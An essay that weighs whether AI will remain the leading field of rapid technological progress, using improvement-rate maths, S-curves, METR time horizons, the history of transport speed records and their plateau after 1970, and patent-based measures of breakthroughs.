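# Whether AI Will Be the Main Field of Future Rapid Technological Progress

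## What would it mean for AI to be the main field of rapid progress?

In any period, a few technologies become many times better while most improve slowly, and the fast ones change from one era to the next. According to a familiar account of the past two centuries, transport advanced fastest from about 1830 to 1970, as trains, cars and aircraft multiplied the speed of travel, then computing took the lead, and now artificial intelligence (AI) has it. Many people predict that AI will keep the lead and account for most of the rapid progress of the coming decades.

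The idea takes several forms. Jabberwocking's blog post *We are all waiting restlessly for artificial intelligence* presents history as a series of "super-technologies", with AI following the computer. *What if we could automate invention?*, an article on the economics of innovation from New Things Under the Sun, begins by contrasting science and technology in general, which seem to be getting harder to advance, with AI, one area where progress looks rapid.

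### Three tests

A leading field is the field in which technology is advancing fastest at a given time, by a stated measure. A burst is a period, usually of decades, in which a field's performance improves much faster than before or after it. The awkward words are "by a stated measure", because people who call AI the main field of progress may mean any of three things:

1. The speed test: AI's measured performance improves faster than that of other technologies.
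2. The invention test: AI accounts for the largest share of important new inventions.
3. The impact test: AI is the largest technological source of economic and social change.

A field can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divided about 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 "domains", each a body of inventions that achieve the same function with the same scientific principles. It then used the pattern of citations between patents to estimate how fast each domain improves. The fastest was network management for client-server applications, the software that looks after networks in which many computers request services from a central one. Few people would call it the main technology of its time, because other technologies had far more impact.

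Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, a publication on the history of technology, argues that information technology has advanced rapidly since about 1970, while transport, energy and manufacturing have seen nothing comparable. Yet American output per hour grew more slowly in that period, by 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014, compared with 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, according to figures Crawford takes from the economist Robert Gordon. Crawford says estimates of the internet's uncounted benefits are at least ten times smaller than the output lost to the slowdown, which seems a decent answer to the objection that these statistics miss free services such as Wikipedia. It does not settle the impact test, however, because that test is comparative, and computing may still have changed the economy more than any other technology after 1970. The figures do suggest that computing's faster progress produced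 less growth than the technologies of the previous half-century had.

Those earlier technologies also cast doubt on the idea that progress has one leading field at a time. Crawford's list for 1875 to 1925 includes the telephone and radio, electric power, the internal combustion engine, synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* discusses the same contrast between eras that advanced in several fields and a present that advances only in information technology. It also discusses genomics as a counterexample. If several fields can advance rapidly at once, AI could be one of them without being the main one.

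The result of the invention test depends on what one counts. Semafor's *US patent data shows where tech growth really lies* (2026) reported an analysis by the patent analytics firm IFI, in which the fastest-growing fields of the previous five years were batteries, sustainable materials and electrolytic processes, which use electricity to drive chemical reactions. AI was not among them. This is only weak evidence against AI being the main field of rapid progress. A field can grow quickly from a small base without having the largest share, a patent count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a founding idea, and AI developers can publish a method or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

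The answer also depends on whether AI counts as a separate field from computing. AI is software that runs on computer chips, so someone who classifies it as computing could argue that computing is still the main field of rapid progress, as it has been for over fifty years.

### Improvement rates and doubling times

The speed test needs a common unit. The usual one is the improvement rate, the percentage by which a technology's performance, or its performance per dollar, rises in a year. If performance starts at Q₀ and the improvement rate is g, then after t years it stands at Q₀ × (1 + g)^t. Performance doubles when (1 + g)^t equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the rate compound into enormous ones:

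| Improvement rate | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% a year | 37 years | 1.2-fold |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 1.6-fold |
| 15% a year | 5 years | 4-fold |
| 41% a year | 2 years | 31-fold |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

The 41% row shows Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 1.9% row shows mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, the slowest-improving domain that Singh and colleagues found.

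Researchers in this field often quote a slightly different measure, which can mislead. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, write performance as Q₀ × e^(Kt) and report K as the annual rate. K is close to g for slow technologies but differs greatly from it for fast ones. Singh and colleagues put network management at 228.8% a year, which sounds as if performance slightly more than triples. Because that figure is K, performance actually grows by a factor of e^2.288, or about 9.9, each year.

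A worse difficulty is choosing what to measure, since AI progress has no unit as easy to count as transistors. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon since 2023 at 130.8 days, or almost sevenfold growth a year.

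A sevenfold rise in time horizon is probably not comparable to a sevenfold rise in transistors. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The paper does not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but it argues that equal multiples of this statistical estimate need not mean equal gains in ability. The main alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. It is broader, but its zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage rise in it has no fixed meaning.

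### Why an early S-curve looks like endless growth

No improvement rate lasts for ever. The standard picture of how it ends is the S-curve, a path of progress that starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a ceiling. The commonest formula for it is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is performance, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint at which performance reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the start. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters. The curve is then almost the same as L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth with no ceiling.

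The logistic divided by that pure exponential equals 1 − y/L, so a technology that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling L is below the exponential by exactly that fraction. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below.

Suppose a technology doubles every year at first but has a ceiling. At 5% of that ceiling, it is less than a month behind a pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Four and a quarter years later, it reaches half the ceiling, and its growth rate is half what it was at the start. After another four and a quarter years, it is at 95% of the ceiling, and the exponential is twenty times higher.

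It is therefore very hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a variant of the logistic curve in which growth stays purely exponential until half the ceiling. It plots four such curves, with ceilings from 0.5 to 5, and they coincide perfectly until each gets close to its own limit. Before then, even unlimited error-free measurements would not distinguish them. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, also warns that real forecasts are biased, because fitting programs tend to bend the curve towards a ceiling as early and as low as the procedure allows.

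In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the midpoint had already passed, in June 2025. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were showing how fragile such forecasts are. The next model to be released landed above their curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this case first in a list of S-curves that people called too soon. However, the data can neither establish a ceiling nor rule one out.

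People also use "S-curve" for the spread of a technology among its users, which slows once nearly everyone has it. In *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, Benson and Magee (2018) distinguish this from improvement in performance, which they treat as exponential. A product can run out of new customers while its performance is still improving quickly.

### Successive technologies and the making of an AI model

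A field can keep progressing after the S-curve of any one technology within it levels off. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rise in the air speed record to three or four generations of engine. Each improved until it neared its physical limits, and then a better one replaced it. The envelope curve, which joins the best performance of successive technologies, can keep rising as long as a successor arrives in time. The air speed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engine.

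Singh and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction. They read the evidence as showing that S-curves describe individual components or short periods, while the record performance of a whole domain follows a noisy exponential over the long run. Air speed is a difficult case for that view because the record itself stopped rising.

Knowing how developers make a modern model helps in seeing what the successive technologies in AI might be. Developers begin with a neural network, a program containing a vast number of adjustable numerical values, and have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the values to reduce the error. This stage is called pretraining, and the error on text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement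 learning: the model attempts problems, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The result depends on training compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of calculations used in training, data is the text and practice problems, and algorithms are the methods. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute and data. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is less well defined, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

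Ge and colleagues treat pretraining and training for reasoning as two technologies, each with its own S-curve, whose contributions multiply. They prove that the product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then levels off. On their account, the smooth trend in AI is a combination of S-curves and lasts only while new breakthroughs keep coming. Their fit placed the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. That date looks wrong, because METR's updated measurements in November 2026 still showed exponential improvement on tasks with checkable answers. This doesn't refute their general argument, since a third S-curve may have begun.

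### General-purpose technologies

The invention and impact tests depend less on AI's own performance than on what other fields do with it. Economists call a technology that matters in this way a general-purpose technology, an idea that goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) summarizes their criteria: most of the economy uses the technology, it improves over time, and it leads to inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam engines and electricity are the usual examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all the criteria, and that its largest effects may come from the secondary inventions it makes possible.

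If so, AI could pass the speed test long before it passes the impact test. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reviews research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that a new general-purpose technology may at first show up only weakly in productivity statistics because firms must redesign processes and reorganise work before they benefit. Crawford notes in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) that past technologies took decades or even centuries to replace older ones completely. Weak productivity growth today is therefore poor evidence that AI will fail the impact test later, though it isn't evidence that AI will pass.

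General-purpose technologies also make the invention test harder to apply. Some economists regard AI as a general-purpose method of invention, a tool for making discoveries in other fields. Suppose a chemist uses an AI model to find a better battery material. A patent office will file the result under batteries, while an AI company will probably announce it as an AI achievement. Both descriptions are fair, but someone who mixes them in one count can make AI's contribution look larger or smaller.

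### Two ways to lose the lead

Progress in AI could slow down, or another field could overtake it. These are separate events with separate causes. If AI improves by 100% a year on some agreed measure and the next-fastest field by 40%, AI could slow to 60% and still lead. It could also lose the lead without slowing at all, if the other field accelerated to 150%. Evidence about AI's own limits, such as a shortage of data or chips, only helps predict whether AI will slow down, so judging whether another field will overtake it requires looking at that field.

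AI could also remain the leading field without progressing rapidly, for example if its progress slowed to 5% a year while every other field advanced 3%. The Jabberwocking post describes the present this way, as a time when the computer age has largely run its course and nothing has replaced it yet.

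## What happened to the rapid progress in transport?

For most of history nobody travelled faster than a horse could gallop. The British science fiction writer Charles Stross starts from this fact in *Shaping the future*, a 2007 talk to engineers in Munich, and describes what followed as an S-curve. Top speed rose slowly after 1800, fastest between 1920 and 1950, and hardly at all after 1970. The records support this outline, although the rise was less smooth than an S-curve.

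### From the horse to Apollo

| Year | Vehicle | mph | km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1829 | Galloping horse | about 30 | about 50 |
| 1829 | *Rocket*, steam locomotive | about 30 | about 50 |
| 1903 | Electric test railcar, Germany | 131 | 210 |
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | about 30 | about 50 |
| 1906 | Stanley steam car | 128 | 205 |
| 1931 | Supermarine S.6B, propeller plane | 407 | 656 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209, propeller plane | 469 | 755 |
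| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, jet | 606 | 976 |
| 1947 | Bell X-1, rocket plane | about 700 | about 1,130 |
| 1953 | Douglas Skyrocket, rocket plane | 1,291 | 2,078 |
| 1961 | Vostok 1, spacecraft | about 17,000 | about 27,400 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, spacecraft | 24,791 | 39,897 |

Early railways improved sustained speed more than top speed. *Rocket* was about as fast as a galloping horse, but it could keep going, whereas a horse tires within a few miles. A good stagecoach averaged perhaps 10 mph. From 1829 to 1903, the rail speed record rose by about 2.0% a year, slightly more than the 1.9% that Singh and colleagues estimated for hair and wrinkle removal devices.

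Some of the early records are doubtful. In 1893 the New York Central railroad claimed 112.5 mph for its locomotive No. 999, based on timings by people aboard the train, and many railway historians don't believe it. If the claim is true, record speeds rose by 2.1% a year from 1829 to 1893. Substituting 90 mph, a more believable figure for the period, lowers the rate to 1.7%, so the doubt makes very little difference to the trend.

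Aeroplanes improved much faster. Their speed rose from about 30 mph in 1903 to 1,291 mph in 1953, a rate of (1,291 / 30)^(1/50) − 1, or 7.8% a year, which doubles speed every nine years. The 30 mph is the Wright Flyer's speed through the air, which is a fairer measure of an aircraft than its speed over the ground. On its longest flight, the Flyer covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds, less than 10 mph, because it was flying into a strong headwind. Starting from that ground speed would raise the rate to 10%.

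However, part of that 7.8% was aeroplanes catching up with trains and cars, which they didn't overtake until about the time of the First World War. In 1903 the fastest vehicle was the German railcar. The speed of the fastest vehicle of any kind rose from 131 mph to 1,291 mph over the same fifty years, or 4.7% a year.

The crewed speed record rose fastest at the end, increasing 19-fold between 1953 and 1969, or 20% a year. Much of that increase came on 12 April 1961, when Yuri Gagarin flew nearly six times faster than the X-15 rocket plane had by then, on a rocket that Soviet engineers had developed from a missile. Even 20% a year was only about half the 41% a year of Moore's law.

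Stross says in his talk that top speed was doubling in less than a decade in the 1930s, but the official air speed record rose only 15% between 1931 and 1939. His claim fits airliners better.

### Where the curve flattened

The plateau, a period when a performance measure stops improving or nearly stops, is clearest in passenger aircraft. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, gives airliner speeds of 170 km/h in the 1920s, 333 km/h for the DC-3 in the 1930s, and nearly 1,000 km/h for the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Speeds rose by about 5.5% a year. Since then they have stayed flat or fallen slightly, and the Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner when Cegłowski spoke, flies slower than the 707. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) page *Supersonic Flight* gives the usual range for airliners as 550 to 600 mph (885 to 965 km/h).

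Progress in vehicle records stalled a little later. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) dates the end of progress in crewed altitude to 1970, when Apollo 13 passed around the far side of the Moon, and counts 53 years without improvement. NASA's Artemis II crew went slightly farther from Earth in April 2026. The crewed speed record has also barely changed, because any capsule returning from the Moon reaches Earth at about 11 km/s. AI Impacts finds a plateau in the land speed record from 1970 to 1997, although a British jet car raised the record by less than 2% in 1983.

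Almost nobody in the aviation industry expected progress to slow. Cegłowski says in his talk that a Boeing engineer in 1965 would have expected 2014 to have routine supersonic travel between any two cities, and probably Moon bases. Boeing was then designing the 2707, a supersonic airliner that would carry passengers at about 2,900 km/h, and the company's best engineers had secured places on the project. According to Cegłowski, the 747 went to the B team. It was meant to carry passengers until supersonic airliners arrived in the 1970s, and freight after that. Boeing put the cockpit above the main deck to make cargo easier to load, which gave the plane its hump.

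Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the SST, in 1971, before the company had finished a prototype. The 747 entered service in 1970, and Boeing built it until 2022.

Europe did get a supersonic airliner into service, the Anglo-French Concorde. It carried its first passengers in 1976, cruised at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) and halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). The 14 Concordes in service carried more than 2.5 million passengers in total, according to Daleo's *Supersonic Flight’s New Golden Age Getting Closer* (2026). The world's airlines now carry that many people in about five hours. The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, soon stopped carrying passengers and ended up hauling cargo. After a fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel, British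 Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, and no paying passenger has flown faster than sound since.

### Why speed stopped rising

Five causes usually come up, and they did not all affect the same vehicles.

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of the air around an airliner flying a little below Mach 1 is already supersonic. Shock waves form there and drag rises steeply, so airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85. An aircraft can fly faster than sound, but its engines then have to overcome the drag from its shock waves for as long as it stays supersonic.

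Engineers measure how efficiently an aircraft flies by its lift-to-drag ratio, which is the weight its wings hold up divided by the drag its engines must overcome. The work needed to fly a given distance is the weight times the distance, divided by this ratio. The ratio is about 17 for a 747 and was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, so Concorde needed roughly 2.4 times as much work to move each tonne the same distance.

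Heat makes higher speeds harder still. Air that comes to rest against an aircraft's nose heats up to T × (1 + 0.2M²), where T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At high altitude, where T is about 217 K (−56 °C), this air reaches about 117 °C at Mach 2 and 334 °C at Mach 3. Aluminium can cope with the lower temperature, but the higher one requires titanium or special steels, which cost far more to buy and shape. The technology did exist, since the SR-71 spy plane flew at Mach 3 for decades, as Cegłowski points out. But an air force operated the plane and did not have to fund it by selling tickets.

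Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat as an early 747. Its slender body held about 100 seats and it took off at up to 185 tonnes, or 1.85 tonnes a seat. The 747 took off at up to 333 tonnes with about 370 seats, or 0.9 tonnes a seat. Twice the weight per seat and 2.4 times the work per tonne implies about five times the energy, but Concorde's engines were unusually efficient at Mach 2, which narrowed the gap in fuel. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American prospects, gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. Oil prices quadrupled within a year or so, and only the national airlines of the two countries that built Concorde ever put it into service.

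A supersonic aircraft produces shock waves along its whole length. As they spread, they merge into two abrupt pressure changes, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to see whether the public would tolerate the noise. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with it.

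The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026), a proposal to lift the ban, explains that the aim was to protect people from sonic booms and that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable boom level. The agency therefore banned supersonic speed instead of setting a noise limit. The ban was simple to enforce, but under it a manufacturer that built a quieter supersonic airliner still could not fly it at supersonic speed over American cities.

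The ban on overland supersonic flight was only partly to blame. It never applied in mid-ocean, yet airlines found work for only a handful of Concordes on the North Atlantic, which was about the best supersonic route in the world, with its rich travellers and long stretch of open water. The ban did make the economics worse, because a manufacturer that can't sell an aircraft for overland routes has to spread its development costs over fewer sales.

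**The end of the space race.** NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975. The United States had spent the money to beat the Soviet Union. Once it had done so, no other customer wanted crewed flights at the speeds of the Moon missions, and the physics of rockets made them expensive to continue.

A rocket gains speed by throwing its own mass backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed vₑ, the total change in speed the rocket can achieve, Δv, is

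Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where m₀ is the mass with full tanks and m₁ the mass once they are empty. Turned round, this gives the mass ratio: m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ). The required change in speed is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the mass ratio.

Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, counting losses to gravity and air resistance. The best common chemical fuel, hydrogen burned with oxygen, has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. The rocket must therefore start with e^2.09, or about 8, times the mass it has after burning its fuel, which leaves one-eighth of the starting mass for tanks, engines and payload. Doubling the change in speed to 18.8 km/s raises the ratio to about 65. Everything except the fuel must then fit into 1.5% of the starting mass, which is less than the tanks and engines alone would weigh. Engineers can drop empty stages on the way up or refuel in orbit, but each additional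 km/s still multiplies the mass they have to launch.

A faster exhaust would help just as dramatically. NASA's nuclear rocket programme tested engines on the ground in the 1960s with exhaust speeds of over 8 km/s, which would cut the 65 to about 10. This next technology on the envelope curve for space travel was partly built when the money ran out and the government cancelled the programme in 1973.

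Passengers preferred cheap travel to fast travel. Each doubling of speed saves less time than the last. On a 3,500-mile journey, going from 30 to 60 mph saves 58 hours, while going from 600 to 1,200 mph saves less than three. Cegłowski attributes the plateau mainly to these shrinking savings. He argues that subsonic jets were "good enough" because very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

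In Concorde's last years, a return trip cost roughly $12,000, compared with perhaps $1,000 for an economy seat on an ordinary airliner. The extra $11,000 saved about seven hours, so it was worth paying for someone who valued an hour at more than $1,500. This comparison overstates the extra cost for people who would otherwise have flown first class, who made up most of Concorde's market.

In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would fly just below the speed of sound and cut journey times by 15% to 20%. Airlines asked for lower fuel bills instead. Boeing dropped the design at the end of 2002 and put much of the same technology into the 787, which flies no faster than the aircraft it replaced but burns about 20% less fuel.

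High costs and weak demand explain most of the plateau in airliner speeds, and the ban on sonic booms made it worse. Crewed spaceflight seems to have stalled mainly because the political contest between the United States and the Soviet Union ended.

### Supersonic flight in 2026

The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal it, and the agency formally proposed a replacement on 2 July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The FAA would replace the speed limit with a noise limit, allowing aircraft to exceed Mach 1 as long as the pressure change at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 2 pounds per square foot. The FAA also plans a second rule, covering noise at take-off, landing and supersonic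 cruise, and aims to finish both by mid-2027. The ban remains in force until then.

Aircraft can meet such a limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so at low supersonic speeds the shock waves bend upwards and miss the ground. This works up to about Mach 1.3 at best. Over land, passengers would therefore travel roughly 50% faster than they do now, well short of the speed Boeing planned in the 1960s. NASA's X-59 research aircraft instead has a shape that is meant to turn the boom into a softer thump.

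The leading candidate to use the new rules is Overture, an airliner planned by the American company Boom Supersonic. The company's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 60 to 80 seats, a speed of Mach 1.7 and an order book of 130 aircraft. That total includes pre-orders, and some orders are conditional. United Airlines, for instance, will take 15 only if they meet its requirements, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

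Boom's schedule for the Overture has slipped. Fortune (2021) reported that the first aircraft would leave the factory in 2025, fly in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. By late 2026 Boom had flown a small demonstrator past Mach 1 but had no full-size aircraft. In October United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said of the 2029 date, "It's not going to happen in '29." Boom fired the core of its engine for the first time on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*), but it still has to develop the complete engine and certify the aircraft.

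Boom's first customers for that core will be AI data centres. The company is building it into a 42-megawatt gas turbine for generating electricity, with deliveries due from mid-2027 and a target of 50 turbines a year by 2029, according to the Ars Technica report relayed in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, told Aerospace America that profits from the turbines pay for the airliner, Overture. That may well be sensible, given that Aerion, a rival with several large aerospace partners, closed in 2021 for lack of money. Even if everything goes to plan, Overture will be slower than Concorde was in 1976.

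### Would computing go the same way?

Stross and Cegłowski both used the history of transport to make a prediction about computers. Stross compared the computing culture of 2007 with the "air-mindedness" of the 1930s, when politicians and publicists thought aviation was the key to prosperity. In both periods, people had lived with rapid improvement for so long that they took it for granted. But a chip can't have more components than atoms, so the number of components must stop growing when engineers reach the atomic scale. Stross concluded that computers are "yesterday's future, and tomorrow will be about something else."

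Cegłowski argued in 2014 that computing had already begun to plateau, for the same reasons as aviation. Processor clock speeds had climbed until about 2005, when Intel abandoned a planned 7 GHz chip because it would have given off 150 watts of heat. Chip makers began putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip, and software no longer sped up automatically. Meanwhile, buyers were moving to laptops and phones, which were less powerful than desktop computers but good enough for photographs and the web. Cegłowski said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but too few people needed one. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

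Cegłowski was right about clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 3.8 GHz in 2005 and at about 6 GHz in the mid-2020s, an improvement of about 2.5% a year. Storage has also improved more slowly than Stross forecast. Stross expected ten euros to buy 100 gigabytes of flash memory by 2017 and 10 terabytes by 2027. In 2026 ten euros still buys 100 gigabytes at most, so the 2027 forecast looks likely to miss by a factor of at least a hundred. This miss supports Stross's general argument, since progress slowed even sooner than the talk assumed.

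But computing as a whole did not level off. The largest graphics processor made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had about 7 billion transistors in 2014. Its 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon that work as one. The count rose about 40% a year, close to the rate of Moore's law. Blackwell draws about 1,000 watts, nearly seven times the level that deterred Intel, but customers have bought as many as Nvidia could supply.

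Stross's prediction failed because it treated demand as fixed. People who want good photographs don't need more computing power once their phones can take them, but neural networks turned out to improve with almost any amount of additional computation in training, and companies were willing to pay for it. No comparable new use emerged for supersonic travel. Stross's talk did discuss AI, which the writer Vernor Vinge thought might progress without ever leveling off, but put it thirty years away. If AI is the "something else" Stross predicted, it has so far kept the older field of computing growing.

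The physical limits in Stross's argument still hold, so the plateau could still come. The accuracy of these two forecasts doesn't show whether AI faces limits like those on transport.

### What improved after speed stopped

There is also an objection to how both talks describe aviation. In a later online discussion, Stross said that aerospace had hit a "performance wall" around 1970, and that the end of Moore's law would bring the same recession and layoffs to computing. Alex Harrowell, a British blogger, replied that civil aviation only became economically and socially interesting once it had reached that wall. *Speed is not the only measure of progress*, a blog post on the exchange, quotes Harrowell as saying that before then, "people watched movies about air hostesses; after, they actually flew." His examples include budget airlines and Kenyan farmers who sent produce to Europe in aircraft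 that would otherwise have flown back half empty. In this view, the important achievements of the period were the 747 and 737, automatic landing and the founding of Airbus, and Concorde was a distraction.

The figures mostly support Harrowell. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and nearly 5 billion in 2024. American domestic fares per mile have fallen by roughly half since the late 1970s, after inflation. Safety improved most and, unlike speed, has not plateaued. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 8% a year, the same rate at which aeroplanes gained speed between 1903 and 1953.

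The growth in air passenger numbers counts against Harrowell. They rose about tenfold between 1950 and 1970, or 12% a year, compared with 5% a year since. Air travel therefore spread fastest, in percentage terms, while aircraft were still getting faster, and the jets of that period helped by making flights cheaper as well as shorter. Most people who have ever flown did so after 1970, but in aircraft whose basic design, a tube with swept wings and engines hung beneath them, dates from the 1950s.

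## How long does one field stay in the lead?

Speed records cover only one measure in one field. To see how long fields usually stay in the lead, researchers need a record that covers all fields, and the longest available is the US patent archive. Most of the inventions in it are minor, so it is hard to pick out the ones that mattered.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than nine million patents from 1840 to 2010 in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*. They assumed that an important patent is worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones.

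### Scoring nine million patents

The method gives a word more weight in a patent if it appears often there but was rare in all patents up to that date. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so the phrase gets a heavy weight. The standard method, which counts a word's appearances in patents from every period, would treat the phrase as common because so many later inventors used it.

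With these weights, the researchers scored the similarity of pairs of patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. They then calculated

importance = (total similarity to patents filed in the next 10 years) / (total similarity to patents filed in the previous 5 years)

A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system resembles many later patents but also many earlier ones, so its ratio is ordinary. The researchers subtracted the average for each year's patents to remove the effect of changes in language, and called the patents in the top 10% breakthroughs. Their index is the number of breakthroughs each year divided by the US population.

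As a test, Kelly and colleagues looked up about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these scored higher than 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when the researchers ranked patents by citations. The Wright brothers' aeroplane ranks at the very top. But the method misses some obvious cases. Morse code ranks near the bottom, and after the adjustment for year, Frank Whittle's jet engine scores lower than about two-thirds of all patents.

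The index has three waves, each with a different mix of fields:

| Wave | Main sources of breakthroughs |
|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Electric light, the telephone, railways |
| 1920–1935 | Chemicals, plastics, electricity |
| 1985 onwards | Computers, communications, genetics |

The first two waves lasted 10 and 15 years, and were followed by gaps of 40 and 50 years. Every wave involved more than one field. Electricity contributed to two waves, so a field can return to the lead decades after its lead seemed to be over.

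Transport supplied a large share of breakthroughs between 1860 and 1910, yet the crewed speed record rose fastest between 1953 and 1969. This measure of breakthroughs leaves out the jet engine, which may partly explain the gap, but it also takes decades to turn a founding invention into a fast machine.

It is unclear whether the third wave has ended. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018), a Washington Post article on an early version of the research, described the wave as the largest of the three but already past its peak, with the number of influential patents falling almost every year since 1998. The 2020 version of the paper still dated the wave "from 1985 to the present".

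This evidence doesn't cover recent AI. The scores stop at 2010, and a patent needs ten years of successors before it can have a full score. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017, so patents filed that year won't have full scores until 2027. Simple patent counts are available sooner. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years, although American AI grants have fallen by about 7% since 2023. But these counts give every patent equal weight, which Kelly and colleagues set out to avoid.

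Kelly and colleagues' method could also overstate AI's importance. If companies start patenting more software, early software patents gain many similar successors, which raises their scores whether or not the patents were important. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and it may already have made the third wave look larger than it was.

### Did progress narrow after 1970?

Another explanation for computing's long lead is that progress in other fields slowed, a view known as the stagnation thesis. Robert Gordon calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century" and argues that progress since then has been fast in entertainment, communications and information processing but slower in food, clothing, housing, transport and health. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation*. The investor Peter Thiel contrasts rapid progress in "the world of bits" with slow progress in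 "the world of atoms", and his venture capital firm made the same complaint in its slogan, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters."

Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress at first doubted that technological progress had slowed, but changed his mind after surveying the evidence. One piece of evidence is total factor productivity, the growth in output not explained by extra workers and capital. By Gordon's figures, it grew 1.89% a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.5% a year afterwards, apart from faster growth between 1994 and 2004. American energy use per person grew for over a century, then levelled off around 1970. Nuclear power stalled at about 20% of American electricity. Crawford's strongest argument is the contrast with 1875 to 1925, when several fields advanced quickly at once.

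Supporters of the stagnation thesis disagree about what caused the stagnation and what will follow it. Thiel blames a culture that has become afraid of risk. Around the time his book *The Great Stagnation* came out in 2011, Cowen predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years. Gordon expects no future improvements to match those made before 1970.

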